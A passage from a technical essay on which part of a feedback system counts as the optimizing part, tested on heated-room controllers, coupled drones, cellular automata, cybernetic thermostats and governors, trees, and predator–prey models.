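Which temperature the investigator watches also matters. Boyd lists constant disturbances to a system's output among those that integral action cancels. *A biology-inspired approach to the positive integral control of positive systems* (2019), which analyzes an integral controller modeled on biology, instead reports that the controller would not reject constant disturbances to the output or to the controller's own dynamics. Both descriptions can be right about the room. With the faulty thermometer, the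 displayed temperature returns to 20 while the air goes to 25, so an investigator who trusts the display would record the disturbance as corrected.

### A heater wired in reverse

Suppose that the heater can also cool, and that an electrician swaps two wires, so that a signal for more heat produces cooling. The heater's output then enters the first equation with a minus sign:

dT/dt = −0.1(T − T_out) − [I + 0.4(20 − T)]

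A room whose temperature was steady starts to cool by 4 degrees per hour. The controller reacts by calling for more heat, which cools the room faster, and the temperature falls below freezing within three hours. The wires are a setting that stays changed until somebody restores it, and reaching the target depends on them. By the description above, they belong to the optimizing part.

But if the electrician had counted the wires as part of the room, along with the heater and the walls, this would be a lasting change to the room that the system fails to correct. If such changes were a small share of the disturbances tested, they would lower r_B only slightly. If the investigator tested only the wiring, r_B would be 0.

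It is impossible to tell from the temperature which part the wires belong to. Reversing the sign of the controller's output would have exactly the same effect on the room as swapping the wires, and doing both would leave the room working normally. The loop's behavior depends on the product of the two signs, so someone who sees only that the loop has the wrong sign cannot tell which side the error is on. *PID Control* likewise multiplies the strengths of the controller and the controlled process to get the loop gain.

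The wires are necessary, like the computer's plug, but they also determine whether the heater pushes the temperature up or down. With the heater unplugged, the room would cool to the outside temperature of 0, whereas reversing the wires drives it lower. The wires don't determine how far the temperature should move, however. Turning the dial is enough to make the room settle at 25, but no way of connecting the wires will do that. It therefore helps to ask whether changing a part can give the system a new target, as well as whether it makes the system fail. By that standard, the set-point qualifies as part of the optimizing part, while the wires belong to it only if the investigator chooses to include them.

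## Freezing one part and measuring influence between parts

The shares r_A and r_B show whether a system reached its target, but not which part brought it there. After someone cools the heated room by 5 degrees, the room drifts back to 20 degrees even if the heater doesn't respond, and the controller only speeds up the return. To find out what the controller contributes, an investigator has to remove its response and leave everything else in place.

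J Bostock's series of posts *Defining Optimization in a Deeper Way* (2022) proposes a test for whether one part of the world, A, optimizes another part, B. The test compares two runs with the same change to B. In the first, A is free to respond to the change. In the second, A repeats exactly what it did in the undisturbed run. If A optimizes B, the effect of the change should fade in the first run and persist in the second.

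A frozen part can still move, but it only repeats what it did in the undisturbed run. A frozen gardener would go through the same movements as on the day when no storm came, and would leave the broken branches as they were. Replaying the old run also disrupts the system less than removing the part. Switching the heater off shows only that the room needs heat. If the heater instead keeps delivering its usual 2 degrees per hour, the room stays at 20 degrees as long as nothing else changes, so any error that appears after a disturbance is due to the heater's missing response.

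### The room with its heater frozen

Suppose the heating is frozen at 2 degrees per hour and the outside air drops from 0 to −10 degrees. The room settles at 10 degrees, where it again loses 2 degrees per hour through the walls. If the outside air stays at 0 but the walls leak heat three times as fast, the room settles at 6.7 degrees. When the controller is free to adjust the heating, the room returns to 20 degrees after either change, so the controller makes the correction.

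Bostock's series turns the comparison into a number. For the room, a simple choice is

G = log₂(|difference from the undisturbed run with A frozen| / |the same difference with A free|).

A value of 1 means the difference would be twice as large without A's response, and a negative value means A's response has made the difference larger. After the drop in outside temperature, the frozen difference approaches 10 degrees and the free difference approaches 0, so G grows without limit.

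After the brief cooling by 5 degrees, both differences approach 0. With the heating frozen, the difference shrinks by a factor of exp(−0.1t), and the room is still 0.68 degrees too cold after 20 hours. With the controller free, the room is 0.15 degrees too warm after the same time, and G is 2.2. Earlier, G is 1.4 after two hours, becomes infinite for an instant after about four hours, when the recovering room passes through 20 degrees, and falls to 1.6 by ten hours. An investigator who reports a single value of G therefore has to say when they measured it.

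### Negative values and chaos

In the fourth part of the series, Bostock reports that the measure can be negative near a stable equilibrium, where one would most expect it to be positive. A small change to the controller shows how this can happen. Suppose we set the strength 0.4 to zero, so that the heater responds only to its running total. The system is still stable and still brings the room back to 20 degrees after any lasting change in the weather that the heater can offset.

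However, the controller responds slowly and excessively to a brief cooling. The total keeps growing while the room is too cold, so the room overshoots, then becomes too cold again, and so on. These swings die away half as fast as the error would have through the walls alone. About 13 hours after a 5-degree cooling, the room is 2.6 degrees too warm. With the heating frozen, it would have been only 1.3 degrees too cold. G is then −0.9, so by this measure the controller is making things worse.

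It is for that disturbance, but the same controller is the only reason that the room returns to 20 degrees in colder weather, when G again grows without limit. A negative value shows only that, at a particular time after a particular disturbance, the system would have been closer to its undisturbed course without the part's response. The part may still be steering.

Chaotic systems, in which small differences grow until they are as large as the system allows, also cause problems for the measure. Suppose B always lies between 0 and 1, and a small difference in B triples at each step when A is frozen but is multiplied by 1.5 when A is free. After 12 steps, a change of one millionth in B grows to about 0.53 with A frozen and 0.00013 with A free, so G is 12.

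That score is high, but the system has corrected nothing, since the difference has grown 130-fold even with A free. With A frozen, the difference has now almost reached its limit, while with A free it keeps growing and catches up after about 34 steps. From then on, G is the logarithm of a ratio between two more or less arbitrary numbers, and it fluctuates around zero. If the initial change had been a thousand times smaller, G would have peaked higher and later. G therefore depends on the size of the initial change and the time of measurement as well as on what A does.

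### Freezing the room instead

So far, the controller has been A and the room B, but the test also allows them to be swapped. Suppose someone adds 1 to the running total while the room's temperature is frozen at 20. The extra 1 stays for good because there are no temperature errors to change the total. If the room is free to respond, it warms up, which removes the extra 1. By the same reasoning as before, the room corrects the controller.

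The table gives G for both tests, with the controller's original settings.

| Hours after the change | Controller's response to a room cooled by 5 degrees | Room's response to an extra 1 in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 3.4 | 7.1 |

From about ten hours on, the room scores higher than the controller because the room's walls remove temperature errors even when the controller is frozen, whereas the total can't return to 2 by itself. The part that is less able to recover alone therefore makes its partner look like the better optimizer.

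Lasting changes don't give the expected answer either. If someone turns the set-point up to 25 while the room is frozen at 20, the total grows by 0.3 every hour. If the room is free, the total stops at 2.5. The room's response again keeps the controller's state from growing indefinitely, even though the room ends up at 25 degrees.

The freezing test is narrower than the asymmetry criterion. It can show that A's response removes the effects of a change to B, and it correctly excludes a part that only supplies something necessary at a constant rate. But in a feedback loop, each part responds to the other, so the difference between the controller and the room appears only when the investigator looks at the temperature specifically, rather than at whichever quantity they just disturbed.

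### Flipping cells on both sides of a boundary

Another possibility is to measure how strongly each part influences the other, on the assumption that an optimizing part affects its surroundings more than they affect it. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) provides a careful way to measure this influence and good reasons to doubt the assumption.

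The experiments use elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbors. These three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. In the main experiment, 210 cells form a ring. Ten adjacent cells, the focal region, follow one rule, and the other 200, the environment, follow another.

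The experimenters drew 2,000 of the 65,536 possible ordered pairs of rules at random, and ran each pair from 16 random starting states. After 64 updates they flipped a single cell and compared the next 32 updates with the undisturbed run. They did this for each of the ten focal cells and for the five environment cells on either side of the region. Three averages summarize the results for each pair:

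- X, the outward influence, is the share of environment cells that differ from the undisturbed run after a flip in the focal region.
- Y, the inward influence, is the share of focal cells that differ after a flip in the environment.
- S, the retention, is the share of focal cells that still differ in the second half of the 32 updates after a flip in the focal region, while the environment replays its undisturbed run.

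The shares include only cells that the flip could have reached by then, since influence travels at most one cell per update. The directional score, S(X − Y), is positive when outward influence exceeds inward influence. The imbalance (X − Y)/(X + Y) runs from −1 for purely inward influence to +1 for purely outward influence.

The directional score was positive for 725 of the 2,000 pairs (36.25%), negative for 900 and zero for 375. The rules in this collection are arbitrary and no region has a task, yet more than a third of the focal regions dominate their surroundings, so outward dominance is evidently easy to get by chance.

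Measuring the retention S involves a freezing test, because the experimenters overwrite the environment with its undisturbed values at every update. They also measured retention with the environment free to respond, in a larger set of 128 starting states. With rule 45 in the focal region and rule 2 around it, 27.2% of the focal cells still differed when the environment was frozen, but only 17.2% when it was free. With rule 30 inside and rule 45 outside, 38.8% differed when the environment was frozen and 44.4% when it was free. Comparing these shares as we compared the temperatures gives a G of about 0.7 for the first environment and −0.2 for the second. The first environment removes part of the disturbance and the second adds to it, though both are rows of cells following a fixed rule. A positive result in a freezing test can therefore come from a system with no identified target.

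### Where the boundary lies

The imbalance also depends on the size of the focal region. For rule 45 surrounded by 200 cells of rule 2, the imbalance was −0.438 when the region was six cells wide, −0.238 at ten cells and +0.115 at 20. An investigator who used the direction of influence to identify the optimizing part would pick the environment at six and ten cells, but the focal region at 20.

LuValle and colleagues point out that widening the region also switches the added cells from rule 2 to rule 45, so the three systems are different. The comparison therefore does not quite show that the verdict depends on where an observer draws the line. They had not tested a change of boundary within one fixed system. One of their control experiments comes closer, because all 210 cells follow rule 30 and the boundary is only a label. The imbalance was still −0.087, although the two regions differ only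 in size.

The imbalance depends on which parts we include in A, so the same system can have several correct values. Suppose a dial determines how much heat an ordinary heater gives off, the heater warms a room, and nothing in the room affects the heater or the dial. If A is the heater alone, it influences one of the two outside parts (the room) and the other (the dial) influences it, so the imbalance is 0. If A is the dial and the heater, influence only leaves A, and the imbalance is +1. If A is the heater and the room, influence only enters A, and the imbalance is −1.

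*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* offers a way to state explicitly where the boundary is. The Game of Life has no built-in division between an agent and its environment, because both are patterns of live and dead cells on one grid. Krakovna and Kumar therefore combine three patterns: an agent p, a context c, and a mask m that marks the cells belonging to the agent. The combined pattern at position (i, j) is

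c_m(p)(i, j) = p(i, j) if m(i, j) is true, and c(i, j) otherwise.

The default mask covers the agent's live cells and a border one cell wide around them. An agent is robust for a target within a set of contexts if the system reaches the target from every context in the set. The starting context can include disturbances that happen during the run, such as a glider (a small moving pattern) that will hit the agent some steps later.

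A mask makes the choice of boundary visible, but the choice still affects the result. For example, a block in the Game of Life is a square of four live cells. A live cell survives if two or three of the eight cells around it are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, so a block on an otherwise empty grid stays as it is. Suppose the target is this block and nothing else.

Deleting any one of the four live cells leaves an empty position with three live neighbors, so the block is complete again after one step. But the system does not correct the addition of a live cell at any of the 12 border positions. Adding one at any of the four corners turns the block into a stable five-cell pattern, and adding one at any of the other eight positions makes everything disappear within four steps.

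With the default mask, which covers all 16 cells, the system corrects 4 of the 16 possible single flips to the agent, or 25%. With a mask that covers only the live cells, it corrects all four possible flips to the agent, and the other 12 flips, which add live cells, count as disturbances to the context. If the investigator tests only these 12 cells of the context, the system corrects 100% of the flips to the block and 0% of the flips to its surroundings, and by the asymmetry criterion the empty border is the optimizing part. The results differ only because of the mask, since the grid, its rules and the 16 flips are the same in both cases.

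The boundary can also determine whether a change counts as damage or as a new target. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* discusses a pattern that works as a Turing machine, whose output depends on its input tape. Changing the input retargets the machine, which also means the machine is not robust to contexts that change the input. Rewriting the tape gives the agent a new target if the mask includes the tape, but it is a disturbance that the agent fails to correct if the tape belongs to the context.

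### Equal influence, opposite results

Even with a sensible boundary, the direction of influence is a poor guide to regulation. A part can correct a disturbance only if the disturbance reaches it and its own action reaches the disturbed part. If influence only flows outward, as with a heater on a fixed timer, the part cannot respond to the disturbance. LuValle and colleagues make the same point with their own scores. They define coupling as S(X + Y), which reaches its maximum of 2 only when X, Y and S are all 1. The imbalance is then 0, so the most tightly coupled controller possible shows no directional dominance.

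They also construct a controller in which one can check this. A random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, represents a challenge, and the controller must output the same bit. A sensor reads the bit, an internal channel passes the reading on, and an actuator turns it into the output, with errors 10%, 5% and 10% of the time, respectively. The output is right if there are no errors or exactly two, because two errors cancel. This happens with probability 0.788.

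A second controller has the same three error rates but reverses the reading before acting on it, so its output matches the challenge only 21.2% of the time. In 100,000 simulated trials each, the two controllers matched the challenge at almost exactly these rates, and a control that ignored the challenge matched it about half the time.

The two controllers have identical influence scores, although one regulates successfully and the other works against the task. Influence here means mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. A sensor that is wrong 10% of the time conveys 0.53 bits about the challenge, the internal channel conveys 0.71 bits about the reading, and the actuator conveys 0.53 bits. Reversing the reading does not change these numbers, just as someone who always lies about a coin toss is as informative as someone who always tells the truth. In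 each controller, inward and outward influence are equal, so the imbalance is 0.

Swapping the heater's wires likewise reverses the effect of every response without weakening the connection between the controller and the room. Measuring the strength of a connection cannot reveal this reversal, because correction also depends on the direction of the response.

Influence is still necessary for this kind of task. LuValle and colleagues prove that a controller with an error rate ε below one half needs at least 1 − h(ε) bits at each of the three links, where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). For the successful controller, ε is 0.212 and the minimum is about 0.25 bits, which all three links exceed. The proof assumes that the challenge is unpredictable, requires different outputs in different cases, and can affect the output only through the controller. A shelter that protects against every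 kind of weather falls outside these assumptions because it needs no information about which kind is coming.

Retention can be similarly misleading. S is high when the effects of a flipped cell persist inside the focal region, but a part that repairs itself would erase them. According to the paper, this erasure is not evidence against agency. S can therefore be lower for a part that recovers from damage than for one that preserves the damage. In the same experiments, a ring in which every cell follows rule 90 has a coupling of 0.123, more than five times the average of the 2,000 pairs, although it has no task.

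The freezing test distinguishes the two controllers if the investigator scores it by success at the task. Suppose someone reverses the challenge after a first run. The successful controller matches the new challenge 78.8% of the time when it is free to respond. When frozen, it repeats its old output, which matches the new challenge only in the 21.2% of cases where it was wrong before. The reversing controller matches the new challenge 21.2% of the time when free and 78.8% when frozen, so responding lowers its success rate by as much as responding raises the successful controller's. If the investigator recorded only how often the output changed, the two controllers would again look the same.

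## Coupled controllers, where each part corrects the other

In the heated room, only one of the two parts is a controller. If both parts are controllers, each can correct for disturbances to the other, and the system may reach its target even after one stops working.

### Two drones keeping a gap

Suppose two drones hover on a line, drone 1 at position x₁ and drone 2 ahead of it at x₂, and each runs a program that keeps them 10 meters apart. Each drone moves at half a meter per second for every meter of error in the gap:

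dx₁/dt = 0.5(x₂ − x₁ − 10)

dx₂/dt = −0.5(x₂ − x₁ − 10)

If e is the error x₂ − x₁ − 10, subtracting the first equation from the second gives de/dt = −e. A gust that pushes drone 2 forward by 4 meters therefore leaves an error of 4 exp(−t) meters after t seconds, which falls below 10 centimeters after 3.7 seconds. Pushing drone 1 back by 4 meters produces the same error, so the system corrects pushes to either drone.

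If drone 1's program stops and the drone hovers in place, drone 2 does all the correcting. The error then shrinks half as fast and takes 7.4 seconds to fall below 10 centimeters, but the gap still returns to 10 meters. The same happens if drone 2's program stops instead. The gap stays at 14 meters only if both programs stop.

For pushes and for single shutdowns, r_A and r_B are both 100%, so the criterion doesn't identify either part as the optimizing one. An investigator could redraw the boundary so that A is both programs and B is both positions. The pair of programs then qualifies as the optimizing part, but only if the investigator stops both at once. Someone who always stops one program at a time would conclude that neither matters.

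The freezing test also gives both drones the same score. Four seconds after a push to drone 2, the gap is wrong by 0.54 meters if drone 1 only replays its undisturbed hovering and by 0.07 meters if it responds, so drone 1's G is 2.9. Drone 2 gets the same score when drone 1 is pushed. These scores depend on measuring the gap. When both drones respond to the push to drone 2, drone 1 flies forward and drone 2 returns only halfway, so the pair ends up 2 meters ahead of where it started. With drone 1 frozen, drone 2 returns all the way to its old position. If we measure drone 2's position instead of the gap, drone 1's G after four seconds is −1.9.

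A drone that responds in the wrong direction is worse for the system than one that doesn't respond at all. If a fault reverses the sign in drone 1's program, the two responses cancel. After the 4-meter push, both drones fly backward at 2 meters per second and the gap stays at 14 meters. If drone 1's reversed response has a strength of 0.4 and drone 2's correct one has 0.6, the error still shrinks, by about a fifth per second. Stopping drone 1 makes the error shrink faster, while stopping drone 2 makes it grow, so by the criterion, drone 2 is the optimizing part in this case.

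The two drones can also be programmed with different gaps. If drone 2's program contains 14 meters instead of 10, and both strengths are 0.5 again, the gap settles at 12 meters, which is in neither program. Drone 1 flies forward because the gap is wider than its programmed gap, and drone 2 flies forward because the gap is narrower than its own, so the pair keeps moving at 1 meter per second.

### Two set-points in one room

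Two controllers in one room can disagree in the same way. Suppose each of them can heat and cool, one with a set-point of 18 degrees and the other with a set-point of 22. Each has half the strengths of the controller in the heated room:

dT/dt = −0.1(T − T_out) + I₁ + 0.2(18 − T) + I₂ + 0.2(22 − T)

dI₁/dt = 0.03(18 − T)

dI₂/dt = 0.03(22 − T)

Let I be the sum of the two running totals. Adding the last two equations gives dI/dt = 0.06(20 − T), and the two direct responses add up to 0.4(20 − T). These are the equations of the heated room with a single controller and a set-point of 20, so the temperature settles at 20 and recovers from a cold spell or an open window exactly as it did before. Nobody could tell from the temperature that there are two controllers, or that neither has a set-point of 20.

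The conflict appears in the outputs. At 20 degrees, the first total falls by 0.06 every hour and the second rises by 0.06. If the outside air is at 0 degrees and each controller starts by supplying 1 degree per hour, then after 100 hours the second is heating at 7 degrees per hour and the first is cooling at 5. Their sum is still 2, which is what the room needs to stay at 20 degrees. The difference between the two totals grows by 0.12 per hour at any temperature, because (22 − T) − (18 − T) is always 4.

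Fixing the 18-degree controller's output at its present value lets the room warm to 22 degrees in about a day. Fixing the 22-degree controller's output instead lets the room cool to 18. Either change stops the room from settling at 20, whereas the system corrects for changes in the weather and the walls. Relative to the room, each controller therefore counts as the optimizing part under this test, although neither has a set-point of 20.

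The freezing test differs from fixing an output because the frozen controller's output would keep falling or rising by 0.06 per hour. To offset that trend, the other controller needs a standing error of 0.06/0.03 = 2 degrees, which keeps the room at 20. So if the 18-degree controller is frozen and the weather turns colder, the room still returns to 20, but more slowly. The replayed output still reflects the 18-degree set-point, even though the controller no longer measures anything.

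The target of 20 depends on both set-points and both rates. The room settles at (k₁s₁ + k₂s₂)/(k₁ + k₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the set-points and k₁ and k₂ are the rates at which the controllers add up their errors. Lowering the first set-point from 18 to 16 moves the room to 19 degrees, as does tripling the first controller's rate from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the second controller made the target depend on this rate, which had no effect on the final temperature when there was only one controller.

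In real equipment, the shared target of 20 degrees would last only until one controller reached a limit. If each controller can heat or cool by at most 5 degrees per hour, the 22-degree controller reaches its limit after 67 hours and stops responding, and the room drifts to 18 degrees. With an outside temperature of 40 degrees, the 18-degree controller would reach its cooling limit first, and the room would drift to 22. With two ordinary heaters that cannot cool, the one with the lower set-point is off after 17 hours, and the room settles at 22 degrees.

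### Circular control in cybernetics

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, has dealt with loops in which each part corrects the other since the 1940s. Several of its writers concluded that it is a mistake to look for a controlling part, even in an ordinary thermostat.

In *Design for a Brain*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) argues that stability belongs to a whole system, not to any of its parts. His example is a gas thermostat with six links, from the effect of heat on a capsule to the effect of the flame on the temperature. Even after a designer has set five of the links, the thermostat's stability still depends on the sixth.

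Ashby also notes that two stable systems may become unstable when joined. For example, suppose each drone measures the gap once a second and immediately corrects 120% of the error. If only one drone corrects, an error of 1 meter becomes −0.2, then 0.04, and so on toward zero. If both correct at once, the error goes from 1 to −1.4, then 1.96, and keeps growing. Switching off either drone would make the system converge, which is the opposite of what the criterion leads one to expect when a controller is switched off.

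To test his theory, Ashby built a machine called the homeostat. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet. A unit sends out a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the center, and the currents from the other three units turn its own magnet. With suitable settings, all four magnets return to the center after a push to any of them; otherwise, they swing farther and farther from it. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees off center, a switch in its unit steps to another of 25 positions, each with randomly chosen settings. The four switches have 390,625 combinations, and the machine keeps changing settings until it reaches a stable combination.

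In one experiment with two units, Ashby reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand. The magnets ran away until the switch in unit 1 moved, and its first new position made the system stable again. After another reversal, the switch had to move three times before the system was stable. The homeostat thus corrects a lasting change of sign, the kind of disturbance that made the heated room run away.

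The switch is a difficult case for any test that makes one change at a time. Disconnecting it while the magnets were stable would have had no visible effect until a second disturbance, such as another reversal.

In *The Cybernetics of "Self"* (1972), the anthropologist Gregory Bateson argues more broadly that no part of a self-correcting system can have "unilateral control" over the rest. He calls the steam engine's "governor" a misnomer if the word implies such control. James Watt's governor is a spindle driven by the engine, with two weights on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outward and partly close the steam valve. Bateson points out that the other parts of the engine determine what the governor does, as do the effects of its own earlier actions, which return to it around the loop. Similarly, when a man fells a tree, each stroke of the axe depends on the cut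 left by the last one, so Bateson includes the tree, the axe and the man in the self-correcting system.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder's 1995 article *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* uses the same governor to model how minds might work without computing. A computer doing the governor's job would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and move the valve. In Watt's device, the angle of the arms and the speed of the engine influence each other continuously, and van Gelder describes them with coupled differential equations instead of a sequence of steps.

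Ranulph Glanville argues in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes* (1982) that which part of a feedback loop is the controller depends on one's point of view. The thermostat switches the heating, but the surrounding temperature, which depends partly on the heating, switches the thermostat. In his encyclopedia chapter *Second Order Cybernetics*, he describes each of the two parts as "controller to the other's controlled". In his column *A (Cybernetic) Musing*, he places control between the elements rather than in any one of them.

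These writers are right that the causes are circular, which is why pulses could not distinguish the controller from the heated room. But two parts that influence each other are not necessarily interchangeable. If the owner of Glanville's thermostat installs a heater twice as powerful, the house stays at about the same temperature, whereas turning the dial up by 5 degrees makes the house 5 degrees warmer. Similarly, the weights and valve linkage of Watt's governor determine the speed at which the engine settles. Bateson says that the governor responds to the difference between the actual speed and an "ideal or preferred" one, but he does not ask which part of the machine determines that preferred speed.

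The symmetry Glanville describes fits the two drones much better than it fits his own example of a thermostat, because either drone can do the other's job and swapping them would change nothing.

### Energy, amplification and the place of the set-point

Glanville notes that people often call the switch in a heating loop the controller because the sensor and switch use little energy and the heater uses a lot. He considers this a leftover from physics, and holds that the two parts are alike in terms of organization and messages. Choosing the part that uses less energy does give the usual answer for the thermostat and the steam engine. It doesn't single out either of two identical drones, which seems right.

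But under the energy rule, irrelevant facts can change which part counts as the controller. If drone 2 carries a heavy camera, it uses more energy than drone 1, so the rule makes drone 1 the controller, even though both drones run the same program. For the two controllers in one room, the result depends on the weather. After 100 hours, the 18-degree controller has the smaller output if the air outside is freezing, and the 22-degree controller does if the air outside is at 40 degrees. Using less energy doesn't give either controller more influence over the room's temperature.

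Amplification is a better version of the same idea. In the thermostat, a weak signal turns a strong flow of heat on and off, and the heater draws that power from its own supply. The heater then warms the sensor directly, without amplification. The two halves of Glanville's circle therefore differ physically, whatever we call them.

This shows the direction in which a small signal controls a large flow, but not where the target comes from. A relay between the thermostat and the furnace amplifies the signal, yet replacing it with any other relay would not change the temperature of the house. Both drones amplify their readings of the gap, and so do both controllers in the shared room, so amplification does not distinguish the members of either pair. It also does not help with the program for the square root of 2, because the formula and the estimate are numbers in the same computer and neither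 supplies power to the other.

*Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001) defines control as maintaining a goal by actively compensating for disturbances. This suggests looking for the part that holds the goal. Ashby recorded the temperature of a heated bath while someone moved the control setting up and down, and the temperature followed each time. He treats the set temperature as the system's goal, which an outside operation can change.

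One can measure this by changing a quantity slightly and seeing what share of the change appears in the target. The table gives these shares for the models discussed so far.

| System | Quantity changed | Share that appears in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Heated room with a running total | Set-point | 100% |
| | Outside temperature | 0% |
| Heated room with the total fixed by hand | Set-point | 80% |
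| | Outside temperature | 20% |
| Two drones | The gap in either program | 50% |
| Two controllers in one room | Either set-point | 50% |
| The same, with the first rate tripled | First set-point | 75% |
| | Second set-point | 25% |

In each system the shares add up to 100%, so they show how far each quantity determines the target. In the first room, the controller determines the whole target. When the total is fixed by hand, the weather also has a share. A plain Watt governor is similar, because the engine's settled speed shifts somewhat with its load. In the last three systems, two parts jointly determine the target, which is a more informative answer than saying there is no optimizing part.

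The shares can be calculated only for quantities in the same unit as the target, such as degrees or meters. They would not show that tripling a controller's rate also moves the target temperature, because a rate is not measured in degrees. They also don't show which part makes the corrections, since a drone whose program has stopped and a relay that the furnace needs to run both have a share of 0%.

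### Does a tree belong in this class?

Flint's main example of an optimizing system without an optimizing part is a tree. In *The ground of optimization*, he imagines one growing in a sealed region of soil and air, 100 meters on each side. Whether it starts as a seed, a sapling or a large tree, it grows toward its maximum size, even if someone moves the soil, strips some leaves or cuts off a branch. If someone cuts it down at the base, it can sprout a new trunk.

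Flint considers two candidates for the optimizing part and rejects both. Natural selection may explain why such a tree exists, but it is not a piece of matter inside the region, and it does not drive the growth of this one tree. The DNA is a better candidate, because it is fragile and stays the same throughout the tree's life. However, every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies is unlikely to affect the tree's overall growth. Flint gives more weight to his other objection, that DNA does nothing on its own. Similarly, he would not call a robot's memory registers the true engine of optimization separately from the machinery that runs the code.

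The tree, divided into roots and crown, resembles the two drones. The roots can grow a new crown, as Flint's felled tree does, and in many species a cut branch can grow new roots. Losing either part slows the tree down, and losing both at once kills it. By the criterion, neither the roots nor the crown is the optimizing part, just as neither drone is.

Dividing the tree into its DNA and everything else gives a different result. Flint says that changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require changing the genetic code in all its cells simultaneously. That would give the tree a new target, and nothing in the tree would restore the old one, whereas the tree does replace leaves that someone tears off. The copies of the DNA together therefore behave like a set-point. Their number only means that an investigator has to change them all at once, just as both drones have to be stopped at once.

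He is right that DNA does nothing by itself, but neither does the dial of a thermostat. DNA is therefore not the whole of the optimizing part, but the tree may still have a part on which its target depends.

The tree still differs from the robot, because the vase is separate from the robot that moves it. The tree's DNA and all the machinery that reads it and acts on it together include nearly every living cell, and those cells are also what the tree is growing more of. Only the soil, water and air around the tree remain separate. The tree corrects many disturbances to these surroundings, such as moving the soil, but it fails if someone burns it to ash, so the asymmetry returns at this boundary. The boundary moves as the tree grows, though, because carbon from the air and water from the soil become part of the tree. The sealed chamber would be comparable only if the crew built new workers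 out of the planks.

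## Predators and prey, and systems where neither part is corrected

Fox and rabbit populations each affect how fast the other grows, and the pair sometimes returns to its old numbers after a disturbance. Nobody designed them to do this, whereas engineers design heaters and drones to correct errors. Whether the populations return to their old numbers depends on the equations used to model them, the kind of disturbance and which population the investigator watches.

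### A cycle that never fades

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently published the best-known model of predators and prey in the 1920s. With all its constants equal to 1, it is

x' = x(1 − y)

y' = y(x − 1)

where x is the number of prey, y is the number of predators, and x' and y' are their rates of change. The units are arbitrary, for example thousands of animals. The prey increase while y is below 1, and the predators increase while x is above 1. If both numbers are exactly 1, nothing changes.

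The model has a conserved quantity, V = x − ln x + y − ln y. Its rate of change is

x'(1 − 1/x) + y'(1 − 1/y) = (x − 1)(1 − y) + (y − 1)(x − 1) = 0.

V is 2 at the resting point and higher everywhere else. Since V stays constant as the system runs, a system that leaves the resting point can't return to it on its own.

Releasing extra prey at the resting point, so that x rises from 1 to 1.5, raises V to 2.095. The predators multiply and the prey decline, then the predators starve and the prey recover, and after about 6.4 time units the system is back at 1.5 prey and 1 predator. It repeats this cycle forever, with prey between 0.63 and 1.5. Raising the predators to 1.5 instead gives the same V, so the system follows the same closed curve from a different starting point. If the target is the resting point, r_A and r_B are both 0%.

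A second disturbance may enlarge or shrink the cycle. If someone again increases the prey by half at their peak, they go from 1.5 to 2.25 and then swing between 0.33 and 2.25. The same increase at the low point takes them from 0.63 to 0.94, and they then stay between 0.94 and 1.06. The second disturbance almost cancels the first here, but only because of its timing.

Krstic (2026), in *Asymmetry Demystified*, uses the same equations as a test problem for control theory and adds a harvester who removes predators. If each predator's risk of being removed is constant at 1 per time unit, the model is the one above, and the populations converge only with feedback. The simplest feedback he considers makes the risk equal to the current number of predators, so that y' = y(x − y). The populations then return to 1 and 1 from any positive starting numbers. Near the resting point, the size of the swings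 halves every 1.4 time units.

The freezing test shows that the harvester makes this correction. A frozen harvester would keep applying the risk of 1 from the undisturbed run, and the populations would cycle forever after a pulse.

### Does the criterion apply to such systems?

The Lotka–Volterra cycles resemble the satellite's orbit in Flint's *The ground of optimization* more than the paths of his billiard balls, which eventually come to rest. Flint classifies neither the satellite nor the billiard balls as an optimizing system. The Lotka–Volterra model isn't one either if its target is the resting point, because it doesn't reach that point from any other starting state.

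So these systems don't refute the asymmetry criterion, because a system that doesn't move toward the target has no optimizing part. An investigator should therefore check that the undisturbed system converges from a range of starting states before comparing r_A and r_B.

This check also limits how often both shares can be near zero. If a system reaches its target from a wide range of values of both a and b, then it corrects every pulse within that range, whichever part the pulse changes. So if both shares are low for pulses, either the pulses were too large, the deadline was too short, or the system wasn't an optimizing system. But lasting changes can move the target itself, so a system that converges reliably may still fail to correct lasting changes to either part.

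### A limit on the prey

The Lotka–Volterra prey never run out of food. Suppose instead that their habitat can support at most 4 units of prey:

x' = x(1 − x/4 − y)

y' = y(x − 1)

The resting point is now x = 1 and y = 0.75, and the system returns to it. The quantity x − ln x + y − 0.75 ln y, which is much like the old V, changes at the rate −(x − 1)²/4. It falls whenever the prey are not at 1, so the swings die out. After a small pulse to either species, the swings halve in size about every 5.5 time units.

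For pulses of any size that leave some animals of each species alive, r_A and r_B are now both 100%, so the criterion is again inconclusive. If someone removes every predator, the prey increase to 4 and stay there. If someone removes all the prey, the predators starve and both populations end at 0. The system corrects neither removal, so complete removal doesn't distinguish the parts either.

An experimenter might not be able to tell this model from the original. With a limit of K units instead of 4, the swings take 1.39K time units to halve. If K is 100, that is 139 time units, and the swings shrink by only 22% in the first 50. An experimenter who stopped then would probably record that the system corrects neither part.

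The predators slow the recovery down. If the number of predators is held at 0.75, the prey equation becomes x' = (x/4)(1 − x), and a small error in the number of prey halves every 2.8 time units. When the predators are free to respond, the swings take twice as long to halve. Competition among the prey for food removes the error, while the predators' delayed response makes the prey overshoot.

### A cycle that recovers its size but not its timing

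Predators in the model so far never get full. The Rosenzweig–MacArthur model adds a limit to how much each predator can eat. One version of it, again with room for 4 units of prey, is

x' = x(1 − x/4) − xy/(1 + x)

y' = y(x − 1)/(1 + x)

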